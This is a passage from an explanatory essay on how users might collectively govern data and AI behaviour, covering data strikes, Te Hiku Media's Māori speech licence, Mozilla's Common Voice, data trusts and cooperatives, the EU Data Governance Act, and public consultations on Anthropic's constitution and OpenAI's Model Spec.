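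Scammers could use the same method to promote a fraudulent product, so companies have good reason to defend against it. But some cooperative schemes would benefit other users. In 2025, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* simulated a book recommender in which readers with mainstream tastes each added a lesser-known title to their shelves. Recommendations improved for readers with unusual tastes, and overall accuracy barely fell. The simulation assumed, however, that 80 percent of the eligible mainstream readers would take part.

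Persuading people to join is difficult when outsiders get most of the benefit anyway. In Hardt and colleagues' simple economic model, a self-interested person joins only if:

success > cost of joining ÷ (1 − share of the benefit that outsiders get)

Suppose complete success is worth 1 to each person, and each person loses 0.1 by joining. If outsiders get 80 percent of the benefit, joining makes sense once the group's success passes 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. If they get 95 percent, the threshold is 2, which is impossible because complete success is only 1. When a data strike wins a better privacy policy for everyone, people who never joined get the full benefit. Strikers therefore have to care about something besides their own gain, or belong to an organisation that shares the loss.

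### A language under its own licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, is an organisation of that kind. It belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) in New Zealand's Far North, according to RNZ. It had decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it asked the community for help, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days.

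The resulting speech recogniser is 92 percent accurate for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). Te Hiku still relied on some outside help. It used Nvidia's software tools (Lee, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*), and a government fund is paying for seven years of its follow-up project, Papa Reo. Papa Reo aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools and keep control of their data, according to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

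Te Hiku differs from Amazon mainly in who sets the terms. People gave their recordings with full consent and still own them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Anyone who uses the tools must accept a licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), that forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations.

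This gives contributors a say in what the system is for, which none of the commercial assistants does. It also suits the way data about one person reveals things about others. Shedlock told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people at once. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports a similar view from the technologist Amber Craig, who sees data as a living treasure that people look after but do not own.

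A licence binds only those who accept it. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet that included more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's team objected publicly, but its licence did not cover recordings that OpenAI had found elsewhere.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, took a more open approach with Common Voice, which it launched in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers check the clips. Mozilla has released the recordings, in more than 100 languages, into the public domain.

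| | Te Hiku Media | Common Voice's public-domain releases |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the speech | Māori speakers, with consent | Volunteers anywhere, with consent |
| Who may use it | Those who accept Te Hiku's licence | Anyone |
| Limits on purpose | No discrimination or surveillance, among others | Almost none |

Open data helps a university or small company that could never collect so much speech on its own. But a volunteer who wanted to support Welsh speech recognition can't object if someone uses the clips to monitor calls in Welsh. Mozilla can leave a clip out of later releases, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Scoop lists Mozilla's machine learning group as a partner in Papa Reo, and in 2025 Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can set their own terms for sharing data.

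Te Hiku's approach depends on institutions much older than its software. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the broadcaster, treats Māori self-determination as "a way of life" rather than a set of legal clauses. As a group, Echo owners have no elders, tribal radio station or shared language to protect. They would have to build an organisation before they could own anything together.

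### Trusts, cooperatives and intermediaries

Lawyers and economists have proposed organisations through which users could act together. In a data trust, people hand decisions about their data to trustees who must act in their interest. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. In theory, either could negotiate with Amazon on behalf of thousands of households and spare each of them many small decisions.

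Data trusts have had little success with ordinary consumers. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one to govern sensor data in a new district of Toronto, but critics questioned its independence, and the company abandoned the whole development in 2020. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran pilots in 2019 to explore how organisations could share data with each other on subjects such as food waste and the illegal wildlife trade. None of the pilots gave consumers a way to bargain with a technology company.

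Cooperatives have done better in health research. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, store copies of their health data with it and decide study by study whether researchers may use them. This works because the researchers need the cooperative's permission to get the data. Amazon and OpenAI already receive their customers' requests directly, so they have no reason to ask a cooperative for this data.

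The EU tried to encourage such organisations with its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. Companies that connect people or businesses with those who want their data must register, stay neutral and keep the service in a separate legal entity. They may not use the data for their own purposes. The law also covers data cooperatives and offers recognition to organisations that collect donated data for the public good.

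Few organisations registered as intermediaries. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the scheme voluntary and relaxing the separation rule, as part of the Digital Omnibus. That might attract more intermediaries, but the law would still make them trustworthy without obliging AI companies to deal with them, which is its main weakness. Requiring companies to honour an opt-out sent by a cooperative on behalf of all its members would do more for chatbot users.

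### Asking the public

AI companies have occasionally invited the public to help decide how their models behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. At the time, Anthropic's constitution was a list of principles that a model used to judge its own replies, and Anthropic trained the model on the results.

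The participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike, which let the organisers favour statements with support across the groups. The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

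Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

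In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from around the world on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts and explained their choices, and OpenAI found that their rankings broadly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some. For example, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular groups because it worried about mass persuasion.

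In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains how Claude should behave and why. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not describe a public vote like the one in 2023. Experts may well write a more coherent document than 1,000 strangers would, but supplying chats that help train Claude gave people no role in writing the constitution.

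### Who speaks for whom

Few people take part in open votes. From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the results were binding only if 30 percent of active users took part. In 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a plan that included abolishing the votes, and 88 percent opposed it. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was less than 0.1 percent. The company adopted the plan.

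A random sample largely avoids this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question, the usual margin of error is at most:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about three percentage points

Anthropic matched its participants to the American population by characteristics such as age and income, which made them more representative. But people who agree to an online exercise about AI may differ from those who don't, and the sample left out Claude's users outside the United States.

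Even a perfectly representative sample contains few members of small groups. About 1 percent of adults stutter, so a panel of 1,000 would include roughly ten of them. How long a voice assistant waits before cutting someone off matters far more to those ten than to the other 990. Majorities can be considerate, as the support for disability rights in Anthropic's exercise suggests, but groups with more at stake need extra seats or a separate vote. Te Hiku partly avoids this problem because its owners are the iwi whose language it records.

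Ajmani and colleagues also warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for appearances and keeps all the power. Both Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Leaving these decisions to the company isn't always bad, since a majority might favour something dangerous, and OpenAI's caution about political persuasion is reasonable. When a company publishes the results, outsiders can also see where it overruled the public and criticise it. But a company that faces only criticism can stop consulting people whenever it likes.

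A company could make a stronger commitment by announcing in advance which questions the public will decide. Amazon, for example, could let a randomly chosen panel of account holders and bystanders decide whether it may train on accidental recordings.
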